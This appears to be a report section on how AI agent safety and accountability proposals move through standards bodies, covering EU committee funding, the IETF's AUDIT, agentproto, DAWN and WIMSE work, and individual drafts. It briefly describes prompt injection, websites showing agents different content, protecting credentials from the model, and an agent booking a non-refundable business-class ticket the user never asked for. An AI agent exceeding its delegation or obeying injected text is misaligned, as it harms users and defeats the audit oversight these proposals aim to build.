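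The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that few people would otherwise represent in standards work. On average, the European Commission gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These sums cover all their standards work, and AI is only part of it. The organisations can take part in JTC 21 but cannot vote.

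The grants seem to fund real participation. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the small business and trade union bodies lead groups. But funding for standards in general doesn't guarantee work on AI. ECOS receives more than twice as much as the trade unions, yet the Commission says it mostly just monitors the AI work. None of the four has an automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, where much of the text originates, and taking part there would require more staff.

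Other schemes support individuals. StandICT.eu pays experts who need funding, and the EU separately funds the recruitment of experts from universities, small firms and civil society. France's national body is using EU money to develop training for JTC 21 members. A safety researcher with a good proposal may therefore get help with the costs, but still needs an employer willing to spare the time.

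### AI-written drafts in 2026

AI tools have made drafts much easier to write, but human reviewers are still scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Mark Nottingham told IETF working-group chairs in July 2026 that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some participants appeared to be bots. In the past, the effort of writing a draft showed that its author was serious. Reviewers now have to work out whether the author understands the proposal.

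Nottingham gave no figures for the flood. Jaime Jiménez (2026), in *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, tried to measure AI use in a snapshot of 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. He took an excerpt of at most a few thousand words from each draft and calculated statistics such as average word length and the density of filler phrases. Four AI models then rated the prose on five qualities, including originality and depth, and their judgements were combined.

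Jiménez found limited machine-like style that did not seem to be growing, though he cautioned that it was early to say. This does not contradict Nottingham, because authors may use AI heavily and tidy the text before posting it, and a group can receive too many drafts however they were written.

The detector is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone of using AI. The best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.46 with the AI signal, formal technical prose can look machine-written, and the tool more often flags people writing in a second language. Jiménez reported no test on drafts whose authorship was known. The scores also varied with subject matter. Drafts for dmsc, the effort on collaboration between agents, had a median score of 56 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a group working on a compact data format.

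An abstract framework for AI accountability would probably score high for the same reason. But most of the dmsc drafts in the July count focused on capability, while the group on encrypted group messaging, a security subject, scored only 14 per cent. Reviewers who used such scores to decide what to read would penalise abstract proposals, whether they concerned safety or capability. An audit advocate could reduce this risk by specifying the exact fields of a log.

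In a February 2026 thread of more than 80 messages, Bob Hinden backed requiring drafts to disclose AI use. John Levine replied that the worst offenders would lie, perhaps because an employer pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. Orie (2026), in *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, suggested that drafts could list the agents and models that helped produce them. Nottingham asked whether disclosure rules would be worth the effort, and whether groups should discount drafts until they have agreed on the use cases.

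Agreeing on use cases first could help safety proposals, because a group that accepts the need to trace an agent's actions has a reason to read drafts about logging. But it could also let opponents stop the work before anyone considers a solution. The outcome would depend on who attends the discussion of use cases.

The surge probably hurts newcomers most, since busy reviewers will rely more on names they know. It would hurt safety proposals more than others if newcomers write a larger share of them, but no one has shown that they do. AI also helps outsiders by translating their contributions and summarising long discussions. Nottingham has released tools that let a model search IETF records and that advise it on the IETF's norms, including that a person must understand and defend anything sent in their name.

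### Does company participation weaken safety standards?

The best evidence that industry participation affects what standards require comes from people inside the committees. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying often reduced ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

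SC 42's standards contain fewer requirements than JTC 21 needs. This may be because large technology companies dominate SC 42 more, as insiders described, but the law could also explain the difference. A European standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only if it contains requirements, so JTC 21 would have to write them whoever its members were.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is also ambiguous evidence. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited this safety-oriented standard. The Commission later judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. However, ISO and IEC expect their standards to define risk this way, so the mismatch doesn't show that Microsoft weakened the text.

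Company engineers have also led strong security and accountability work. Eric Rescorla, then at the browser maker Mozilla, edited TLS 1.3. In 2013, three Google engineers published the IETF's specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets website owners spot false certificates issued in their names. Audit advocates want something similar for AI agents.

Google had good reasons to support those logs. False certificates put users of its browser at risk, and the logs mainly expose mistakes by the authorities that issue certificates. A company that logs its own agents' actions would be paying to collect evidence about itself. Whether a proposal burdens a company may therefore predict that company's position better than whether the proposal is about safety.

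The argument for including companies in standards committees is that they know what they can build. The European Commission rejected a suggestion to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of technical expertise. Private companies are also the main users of the finished standards. Without them, a committee might write an audit requirement for data that their systems don't record.

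This is a good reason to include implementers, but not to let them outnumber everyone else or hide their clients. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they improved protections by actively taking part in working-group debates. Comparing a draft's binding requirements before and after companies comment would be a fairer test of the companies' influence.

### Government AI safety institutes

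Government institutes could supply technical experts who don't work for the companies concerned. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed this in 2024, when Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had such institutes. It found that their involvement in standards had been "fairly limited" and that most would need wider mandates and more staff.

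The paper considered three routes. Institutes in allied countries could write standards together, which would be fast but might lack legitimacy elsewhere. The United States and China could negotiate a shared baseline, perhaps with other countries. Or the institutes could advise their national bodies in SC 42, which would be the easiest to arrange but the slowest. An institute's expert might then join a technical working group, but the national standards body would still cast the country's vote.

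Two of the main institutes have since changed their names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards and opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. It has a clearer role in standards than most institutes had in 2024, but may not favour binding safety requirements.

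The EU's AI Office, which the 2024 paper treated as similar to an institute, has become closely involved. By February 2026, seven officials from the Commission department that includes the office were registered as observers in JTC 21. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with their scope and level of technical detail. The officials advise on the law but don't write the standards or vote on them, so the committee still depends on others to draft them.

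## Starting a new IETF group: agent auditing and agent communication

An advocate with time and an employer's support still needs a working group. If none has a suitable charter, the next step is usually to ask for a BoF session. Five efforts on AI agents and other automated software went through some part of this process in 2025 and 2026.

| Effort | Purpose | BoF session | Status in early December 2026 |
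|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Let bots prove to websites who runs them | July 2025 | Chartered in October 2025 |
| DAWN | Let software find AI agents | July 2026 | Chartered by late October 2026 |
| agentproto | Let agents manage long tasks with people, tools and other agents | July 2026 | No charter on record |
| DMSC | Study gateways between agents | July 2026 | Did not seek a group |
| AUDIT | Record who authorised an agent and what it did | Refused for July 2026, held in November | No published result |

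### What AUDIT would record

AUDIT stands for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT posted the first version of its architecture in May 2026 and revised it in September. In its revised form, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that ordinary logs capture isolated events. A bank's log may show that a payment went through without linking it to what the customer asked for or who approved it.

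In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Software from three parties took part, so the user doesn't know which of them to ask for a refund.

With AUDIT in place, the same booking could run like this:

1. The user's app saves the request for a cheap flight as an *interaction record*. The job gets a trace identifier, a label that every later record will carry.
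2. The user's agent authorises the agency's agent to make the booking. It saves a *delegation record* that names both agents, what the agency's agent may do and any limits, such as an expiry time.
3. Along with its request, the user's agent sends the audit context. This contains the trace identifier, a reference to the previous record, the names of the agent and the user it acts for, and the delegation chain so far. It could travel in the headers of a web request or inside an access token, the digital pass a service checks before it allows an action.
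4. The agency's agent passes the job to the airline's agent in the same way. It adds to the delegation chain but may not remove or reorder the earlier names.
5. If the user approves a higher fare along the way, an *authorisation transition record* stores the old permission, the new one, and who changed it.
6. The airline's booking system issues the ticket and saves an *action record* of the request as it arrived, whatever the agents report having sent.
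7. An auditor collects all the records with that trace identifier and compares them in order.

If the user's request and the first delegation record both specify the cheapest fare, but the agency's delegation record allows any class, the agency's agent probably made the error. If every record up to the airline specifies economy, the error was probably the airline's.

Kühlewind and Birkholz include sample records for a different task, managing a calendar, which contain discrepancies an auditor would look for. The agent's token only lets it write to a calendar, yet the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email. The user also approves calendar writing two minutes after the agent has created an event. The samples are placeholders and probably not meant to be consistent with each other. In real records, an auditor would ask where the email permission came from and what had allowed the agent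 to create the event.

### How far an auditor could trust the records

An agent that keeps its own records could falsify them, so the architecture has two optional safeguards. The first, attestation, attaches evidence of what software a machine was running, and in what configuration, when it produced a record. It would build on the work of RATS, the IETF's group on proving the state of remote machines. The second, a transparency log, is a register whose operator can add entries but can't change old ones. It issues a receipt for each record, using a design from SCITT, the IETF's group on such registers.

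A receipt would stop the airline from quietly rewriting its record after a complaint. It wouldn't prove that the record was true, because a log can issue a valid receipt for a false statement. An auditor would therefore compare the agents' records with those the airline made independently.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want someone independent of the agent to run the auditing service. They also allow a simpler option, where each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent. They acknowledge that the architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, or a model whose aims differ from the user's. The architecture also works only after the fact, so the records could show who was responsible for the business-class ticket but would not block the purchase.

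Privacy may be the harder problem. People put medical, financial and commercial secrets into prompts, and an audit record could preserve them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and storing the conversation elsewhere. The trace identifier is harder to protect, because if it lets an auditor link a user's activities across services, it lets other people link them too. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it so only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service where no one needs to link the activities.

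*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a traveller who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Browsing records might show only visits to airline websites, but the instructions to the agent would reveal the condition, the interview and the wish to keep it secret. A privacy specialist could oppose AUDIT for this reason and still accept that someone must answer for what agents do.

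### The refusal in July

On Wednesday 20 May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a draft charter and asked for comments before Friday, when they would decide whether to request a BoF. Thomas Fossati replied that there was "quite a lot of overlap" with four existing groups: RATS, SCITT, OAuth (which standardises how people give software limited access to their accounts) and WIMSE (the workload identity group). Fossati thought this was "both good and bad" and suggested alerting those groups. Birkholz then sent the text to the RATS list in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026).

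In a message signed Mirja and Henk, the authors told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on the group's work on authorisation and delegation. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the announcement, wanted guidance on how a delegation chain would work when one of its steps didn't use OAuth. In the flight booking example, a travel agency whose systems rely on cookies or older access keys could leave a gap in the middle of the chain.

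The formal request followed on 22 May, with revisions on 27 and 28 May. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to form a working group and expected about 100 people. The third proponent was Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The request listed technology overlap with six groups: Fossati's four, Web Bot Auth, and the group that maintains HTTP. Most of the proposed work would adapt existing protocols, and the only entirely new item was a data model for the records. On open-source implementations, Kühlewind wrote only that logging frameworks such as OpenTelemetry might implement the work.

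Under the draft charter, the group would produce an architecture, data models, protocol extensions and deployment advice, but would not write auditing policies or compliance frameworks. So even if the group had succeeded completely, it would have left regulators and customers to decide who had to keep the records.

The public history of Kühlewind's request shows its status changing from "Proposed" to "Declined" on 6 July, with no reason given, and the IETF doesn't appear to have published one elsewhere. IETF leaders may have turned AUDIT down weeks earlier, and an official may have updated the database only when the programme was final. The leaders had approved the agentproto session on 11 June, and the official who entered AUDIT's refusal on 6 July posted the link to agentproto's meeting materials the same day.

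### The hearing in November

AUDIT got a 90-minute BoF at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed no presentations of draft solutions. It set aside ten minutes for the architecture, fifteen for three use cases, and forty for the charter and open discussion of its scope. The use cases were an ordinary user's agent, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. Jonathan Rosenberg, who had also written a framework draft for agentproto, was to present the first use case.

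The chairs planned to end the session by asking the room questions, but no minutes, counts or decision appear to be public. Flanagan mentioned the session in an account published on 1 December but reported no outcome. Of the five stages of traction, AUDIT has reached "heard", and there is no evidence yet that it has gone further.

### Agentproto and the show of hands

Agentproto requested its BoF only five days before AUDIT requested its own. Krishnan (2026) filed the Agentproto request on 17 May in *Agent Communication Protocols*, and 368 people attended the session on 23 July, according to the IETF's attendance list.

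Its supporters wanted to standardise an agent "session", which would keep track of a task across many exchanges. In one of their examples, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the instruction has to reach the right company through several other agents. They also proposed a framework to explain how sessions would fit with other groups' work on identity, authorisation and discovery.

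The chairs asked eight questions by show of hands. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) give the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
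| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees backed forming a group with this charter by 154 to 51, but only 38 called its scope correct, while 124 rejected it. So at least 116 of those who wanted the group did not endorse its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, cautioned against confusing "correct" with "complete". Many people may have wanted the IETF to start a group and fix the charter along the way.

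Some of the objections were about safety. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter categorically excluded "AI agent behavioral security". Bisht didn't expect the protocol to solve problems such as deepfakes, but wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media.

Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that the charter used auditability as a reason for the work without saying who would be responsible for an agent. The charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but their credentials identify software while it is running, and they expire. If an agent deletes a company's files and its credential expires the same day, an investigator still needs the name of a lasting owner. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat durable ownership as a missing building block or assume others were handling it, and if so, where. The draft minutes record no answer. Thomas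 Hardjono raised a similar point about legal liability and said the American Bar Association was interested.

AUDIT could supply part of the answer. Its delegation chain starts with the person or organisation the agent acts for, and its records are meant to outlast the agent. But AUDIT wasn't on the July programme. In its slides for the session, the IETF referred questions of discovery, identity and authorisation to named groups elsewhere, none of which worked mainly on accountability.

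Most of the recorded criticism of the scope was that it was too broad or too vague. Brian Trammell wanted the group to find the smallest set of new functions agents needed. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for others to prove that agents could pass complicated authorisation information around safely. Ted Hardie proposed keeping the framework but rewriting the charter to focus on passing context between parties who don't automatically trust each other. The show of hands didn't record how many of the 124 agreed with each critic, so it would be wrong to read the vote as a demand for more safety work.

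Hardie's version would bring agentproto closer to AUDIT, which also needs to pass context along a chain of agents. Zaheduzzaman Sarker described context propagation as a matter of traceability and accountability. If agentproto standardised the mechanism, AUDIT could perhaps add its delegation chain to it without persuading every service to support a separate one. The drawback is that an audit feature inside a communication protocol would be easy to make optional.

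### Whether agentproto has a charter

Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus", but the IETF's minutes don't support this. They record that the show of hands was non-binding and that the chairs would confirm any consensus and reopen the scope on the mailing list. Only the IESG, the steering group of area directors, can approve a charter. Later in the article, Hayes wrote that the charter still had to be rewritten before the IESG could review it.

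At the start of July, the IETF's page for agentproto listed it as a BoF with no charter. In its 1 September summary of the Vienna meeting, the IETF (2026) said only that discussion was continuing on the mailing list. In October, another new group's charter gave agentproto as an example of a group to coordinate with. This suggests that people expected agentproto to become a working group, but it isn't evidence of approval. With no charter on record, it is safest to treat agentproto as a proposal.

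### How DAWN got its charter

DAWN had an unpromising birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session in July and became a working group in about three months. In *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, Farrel (2026) asked for a group that would let software find other software without knowing its location or capabilities in advance. The IETF leadership had approved the BoF by 12 June.

At the session on 21 July, participants could not agree on what DAWN was supposed to find. Some imagined searching the whole internet for, say, an agent that translates French into English. Eric Rescorla, who edited TLS 1.3, called discovery at that scale implausible. Rosenberg called it unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to discovery within a single organisation. Benjamin Schwartz thought the useful problem was closer to finding a printer on a local network, which existing technology may already solve.

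Several people asked for trust to be part of the work. M. Usama Sardar said that "trust being out of scope does not make much sense" if software was going to discover possibly malicious agents across the internet. Ihsanullah wanted the group to list the identity and accountability properties it depended on before designing a protocol. Steven Mih asked for verifiable records of what agents had done.

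Éric Vyncke, the area director responsible, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group wouldn't try to "boil the ocean". At the end of the meeting, he was more positive than before but still unsure whether the IETF would charter anything. He planned for discussion until September and a review by the IETF's leadership in October, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The minutes contain no vote counts, and an area director's willingness to keep revising a charter can evidently matter more than a show of hands.

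A BoF only advises the area director, but Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, interpreted the lack of a charter that week as the IETF declining to create the group. By late August, a shorter charter with a new name, Discovery of Agents With Names, was out for comment. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) lists the final version as approved and the group as active by 22 October.

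The approved charter covers discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and between parties who already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities, and judging whether an agent is trustworthy. The group may take on these tasks under a later charter. Unlike the IETF's August text, the approved charter also commits the group to protecting the integrity of discovery information, so that an attacker can't alter an agent's listed address unnoticed.

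DAWN's charter therefore gained a security requirement but still left out identity and trust. A shop's customer could use DAWN to find the shop's agent and be confident that nobody had tampered with the listing. The customer couldn't use it to find out whether the agent behaves well or who will pay if it doesn't.

DMSC's session on 22 July examined gateways that would forward requests between agents and control what the agents could do. The IETF announced in advance that the session would not form a group, and hoped the discussion would feed into agentproto. Hayes called the result a "quiet exit", but DMSC hadn't asked to form a group, so this was not a failed attempt to start one.

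### Web Bot Auth

The IETF can move quickly on a proposal meant to improve accountability. Web Bot Auth lets automated visitors to websites, such as the crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI models, prove cryptographically who operates them. A site with an aggressive crawler could then complain to the operator or block the crawler, without guessing who runs it from an internet address.

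In polls at the BoF on 21 July 2025 (IETF, 2025), 120 people said the IETF was the right place for the work, one disagreed and six had no opinion. In a second poll, 84 were willing to help write or review the charter and 16 were not. The IESG approved the charter on 23 October, subject to one edit (IETF, *Minutes interim-2025-iesg-21*, 2025).

That was 94 days after the BoF, almost exactly as long as DAWN took a year later. Participants agreed less about agentproto. When its chairs asked whether the IETF was the right place, 16 per cent of those who chose yes or no said no, compared with less than 1 per cent for Web Bot Auth.

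However, Web Bot Auth is an imperfect comparison for AUDIT. Like other forms of authentication, it serves capability as well as accountability. The operator of a well-behaved crawler has a reason to identify it if sites would otherwise block it, and site owners want to know which bots to let in. Companies would have more to do under AUDIT, which would involve keeping linked records of what their agents did and letting an outsider inspect them.

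### Why AUDIT had to wait

The IETF gave no reason for refusing AUDIT a session in July, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Proposals about agent communication may have crowded it out. Three of the five BoFs in Vienna dealt with how agents communicate and coordinate. The IETF gave DMSC a session even though DMSC, unlike AUDIT, was not seeking a working group. Someone who believes that the IETF neglects accountability could reasonably cite that choice as evidence.

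The rest of the record fits this explanation less well. AUDIT got a hearing at the next meeting, and a leading agentproto contributor was scheduled to speak about one of its use cases. The IETF had already created Web Bot Auth. Capability proposals can also fail to get a session. Hayes reports that the IESG turned down an earlier request for a BoF on finding agents through the internet's naming system. Competition for time may have delayed AUDIT by four months, but there is no sign that anyone rejected auditing as a subject.

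Overlap with other groups is a more specific explanation. Fossati raised it before the request, and Kühlewind listed six overlapping groups in the request itself. If AUDIT mostly needs adaptations of existing protocols, an area director might ask why the groups that own those protocols can't make the changes. The best answer is that each group covers only part of the flight booking. OAuth deals with the permissions and SCITT with the receipts, and someone has to connect them to what the user asked for.

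Overlap alone doesn't make a proposal redundant, either. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the two bodies' AI work than one might expect. Agentproto also relied heavily on other groups and still got its session. Its supporters argued that no existing protocol managed an agent's context through interruptions and reconnections. AUDIT's comparable feature is the common record format, and the case for a separate group would be clearer if the charter started with it.

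AUDIT was also less mature than its competitors. Its proponents circulated the charter two days before filing the request and called it "early work". Supporters of agentproto had held a well-attended side meeting at an earlier IETF gathering, and Hayes counted 12 drafts on DAWN. AUDIT's request cited an architecture and one proposed format for recording conversations. By November, its proponents had revised the architecture and lined up speakers for three use cases. Immaturity and overlap together probably explain the July refusal better than crowding out does, although neither has more official confirmation.

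AUDIT's broad scope doesn't easily explain why it was refused a session, because agentproto got one with a scope that most of the room then rejected. Breadth could still decide whether AUDIT gets a charter. DAWN succeeded after its supporters narrowed its scope, and AUDIT's proposed charter from May ranged from prompts and approvals to web protocols and deployment advice.

The scope of an audit proposal is harder to narrow than that of a discovery proposal. Finding agents in one shop is useful even if nobody can search the internet for them, but an auditor who has the airline's action record without the user's request can't tell whether booking business class was a mistake. AUDIT could perhaps begin with delegation records, which would at least show who passed authority to whom, and leave prompts until later. This would also reduce the privacy risk.

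The pressure for narrow charters affects safety in other groups too. Vyncke had a good reason to keep trust out of DAWN, and agentproto's supporters had a good reason to leave identity to specialists. But if every group does the same, none of them addresses who is accountable for an agent, even if nobody opposes doing so. Ihsanullah raised versions of this problem at both BoFs.

Demand from implementers may matter most. At the agentproto session, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 offered to implement the protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind two existing protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Hardie, one of DAWN's critics, made a similar point in advising that group to start from what people were already using.

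AUDIT has not yet named a company that has committed to implementing it. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that financial rules, such as the EU's payment services directive, already require transactions to be attributable and authorised, which gives banks a reason to want better records. A company whose agents rent cloud servers might also pay to find out who approved the spending. The airline in their flight example has less reason to take part, because its own record might show that it owes the customer a refund.

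## Using existing groups and community groups

A safety advocate can avoid the charter process by presenting a proposal as an extension of a group's existing work. Suppose a retailer wants to know which of its AI agents issued a refund and who allowed it. An engineer could ask the IETF for a new group on agent accountability, as AUDIT's supporters did. Or the engineer could point out that an agent is running software, that WIMSE already gives running software an identity, and that OAuth already lets one party give another limited permission. The engineer would then only have to persuade an existing group to adopt a draft applying these standards to agents.

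### Treating agents as workloads

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) took *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* to an existing group, the IETF's WIMSE working group. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They define an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until it finishes a task. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a set of functions that a company can assemble mostly from existing standards, and propose no new protocols. WIMSE had adopted the draft by 9 September 2026, and the text continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

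Under the July version, the retailer's refund agent could work like this:

1. The retailer's platform starts the agent and checks what software it is running and where. Kasselman and colleagues call this "posture assessment".
2. The platform gives the agent a unique WIMSE identifier and a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. The credential must have an expiry time. The language model must not have access to it, so a malicious message can't trick the model into revealing it.
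3. A manager approves the agent's access to refunds through OAuth. The manager's password stays secret from the agent, which receives an access token naming both the agent and the manager.
4. The agent shows the token to the payment service, which checks who is asking and what the token allows.
5. The payment service can swap the access token for a transaction token that covers only this refund. A thief who found the transaction token in an internal log couldn't use it to change a $40 refund to $4,000.
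6. The retailer logs the authorisation decision. If the manager's account is later disabled, a warning can go to the services involved, and any service that receives it must stop accepting the old permission.

Several of these rules directly support accountability. Companies must keep enough records to reconstruct what an agent did and with what permission, which Kasselman and colleagues call "a security control, not solely an operational feature". Clicking "yes" in an agent's own window doesn't count as permission unless the authorisation server also issues a grant.

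However, AIMS doesn't always identify a responsible person. An agent can obtain permission on its own behalf, and its token then doesn't have to name a human. If a refund agent ran overnight this way, the retailer could identify the agent but might have to look elsewhere to find out who was responsible for it. The July version was also intended to become an informational document, which has less authority than an IETF standard.

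### How WIMSE came to adopt the draft

Kasselman and colleagues posted the first version of their proposal on 2 March 2026. They shared it with the OAuth and WIMSE groups and a mailing list about communication between agents. That month they also took it to DISPATCH, the IETF group that helps find the right place for new proposals. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* slides list three outcomes they hoped for: sponsorship by an area director, adoption by an existing group such as OAuth or WIMSE, or perhaps a new group.

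WIMSE discussed the draft at an extra meeting on 3 June. According to slides published by the IETF, its chairs reported in July that the discussion had been lively but that there was no call for adoption yet, explaining, "We're getting things out the door first!" The group had seven documents of its own to finish.

The existing group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues about six months after it was first posted. DAWN went from its BoF session to a charter in about three months, but a new group still has to adopt its first drafts. Kasselman and colleagues avoided negotiating a charter by using an existing group, but they had to wait while it dealt with earlier work.

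Presenting agents as workloads was probably not enough to win adoption. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) did the same, and its third version is dated two days before Kasselman and colleagues posted their first draft. Ni and Liu both work for Huawei, while the draft that became AIMS had authors from six companies and covered permissions and monitoring as well as identity. Wide backing may have helped, since the IETF is wary of work that looks like a single vendor's project.

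Many drafts also competed for WIMSE's attention. At the July meeting, the IETF gave several individual drafts on agents five or ten minutes each, including five minutes for one on checking that a human had authorised an action. The IETF's archive shows that in the first five days of September, people promoted at least three more drafts on the WIMSE list about delegation between agents or tying permission to an exact action.

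### What OAuth, RATS and SCITT could add

The OAuth group has adopted a draft that lets software identify itself to an authorisation server with a SPIFFE credential. SPIFFE is a widely used identity system that fits WIMSE's model, and its credentials can replace the long-lived secrets that programs often use. The draft applies to any workload, so agents benefit without OAuth treating them as a special case. Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the AIMS draft, cited this work in the June meeting's chat, which the IETF published. In the same chat, Pieter Kasselman suggested that OAuth's "act" claim could help fill a gap. The claim is part of a token and names the party acting for someone else, and claims can be nested to show a delegation chain.

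OAuth can help only where services use it. Sweeney raised this gap in feedback on AUDIT, giving the example of a shopper whose agent buys from eBay, StockX and many small shops. Sweeney wanted AUDIT to define evidence tied to the contents of each action, whatever login method the shop used.

Long delegation chains cause another difficulty. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms were designed for a few handovers within a single trust domain, roughly the systems one organisation controls. They may therefore work well for the retailer's own refund agent but poorly for a chain of agents belonging to five companies.

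RATS standardises attestation, in which a verifier checks a machine's evidence of what software it is running and another service then decides whether to trust the machine. The payment service could use this to refuse a refund if someone had altered the agent's code.

AIMS makes attestation optional. In the March slides, attestation was one of the system's main components. By July, Kasselman and colleagues had made it one possible part of posture assessment, which can also draw on the operator's own assertions. They required no particular kind of evidence. This makes AIMS easier to deploy, but a service can't assume that an independent party has checked the agent's software.

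SCITT designed its transparency logs for suppliers' signed statements about their products, and AUDIT's supporters want to use them for agents' records. A log's operator checks each statement against a policy before recording it. When Birkholz sent AUDIT's charter to the SCITT list, Dick Brooks asked how the people and agents in the records would prove who they were. Mirja Kühlewind replied that AUDIT would rely on other groups for identifiers and added a sentence to the charter saying so. Brooks agreed, and suggested verifying those identifiers before a log accepted anything. So a group dedicated to auditing would still need WIMSE or something like it for identifiers.

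RATS and SCITT mostly appear in these proposals as components. It is less clear whether either group has adopted a document specifically about agents.

### What happened to individual drafts

The AIMS draft is one of several proposals about agents that people have submitted to the IETF without a new group behind them.

| Draft | Purpose | Latest known step | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Apply identity and permission standards to agents | In WIMSE by 9 September 2026 | Adopted |
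| ai-safety.txt | Let a website declare itself safe for agents | Posted 6 July 2026 | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Delegation receipts | Let users sign a record of what an agent may do | Tenth revision, 13 June 2026 | Individual draft, this version expires 15 December 2026 |
| Verifiable agent conversation records | Record conversations with agents in a common format | Cited in AUDIT's request, May 2026 | Supporting document for AUDIT |
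| Agent Considerations | Help AI agents write code from IETF specifications | Only version posted 5 November 2025 | Expired May 2026 |

*Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025), the draft that expired, proposed adding a section to IETF specifications to help AI agents turn them into working code. It was not a safety proposal, though the title is easy to misread because RFCs contain a section called "Security Considerations", which discusses risks. Birkholz went on to propose AUDIT the following May, so the draft may have lapsed simply because its authors had other priorities.

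Fane (2026), in *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration*, proposes a text file that a website would publish at a fixed address. In three of its six optional fields, the site could declare that its content is safe for agents, that it has protected its pages against prompt injection (hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions), and that it shows agents the same content as people. The other three would give a security contact, a link to outside verification and the date of the last check.

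A hostile website could declare itself safe. Fane acknowledges this and forbids agents to relax their defences solely because of the file. Agent makers therefore have little reason to read the file, although it could help expose some dishonest sites. An agent could fetch a page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and distrust the site if it had promised identical content but served different versions. The verification link would also be useful if agents had a verifier they trusted.

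*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) addresses the harder problem of whether a user can trust the company that operates an agent. Before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt listing what it may do, what it must never do and when its permission ends. The receipt also contains a hash of the company's instructions to the agent and goes into a log that nobody can alter undetected. If the company later changes those instructions, the hash no longer matches. An optional check blocks the agent if the company has switched AI models.

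Nelson has published working code and offers a hosted service, but the draft is 78 pages long and introduces three new mechanisms, including a trust score that falls when an agent behaves unusually. Users would also need private keys to sign their receipts. A working group would have much more to examine and agree on than it did with AIMS, which mainly combines existing standards.

The adopted draft had authors from several companies and clearly fit an existing group. Fane and Nelson each wrote alone, and both emphasise that their proposals cover something existing groups don't. Fane calls ai-safety.txt "orthogonal" to the work of the IETF's AI Preferences group, which is developing a way for websites to state how AI systems may use their content. Nelson argues that WIMSE and OAuth assume the user trusts the operator. These gaps are good reasons to want the proposals, but they also give the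 nearest groups a reason to call them out of scope.

One adoption is too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Ai-safety.txt was only five months old in early December, and the AIMS draft took longer than that to be adopted.

### W3C groups on AI safety and agents

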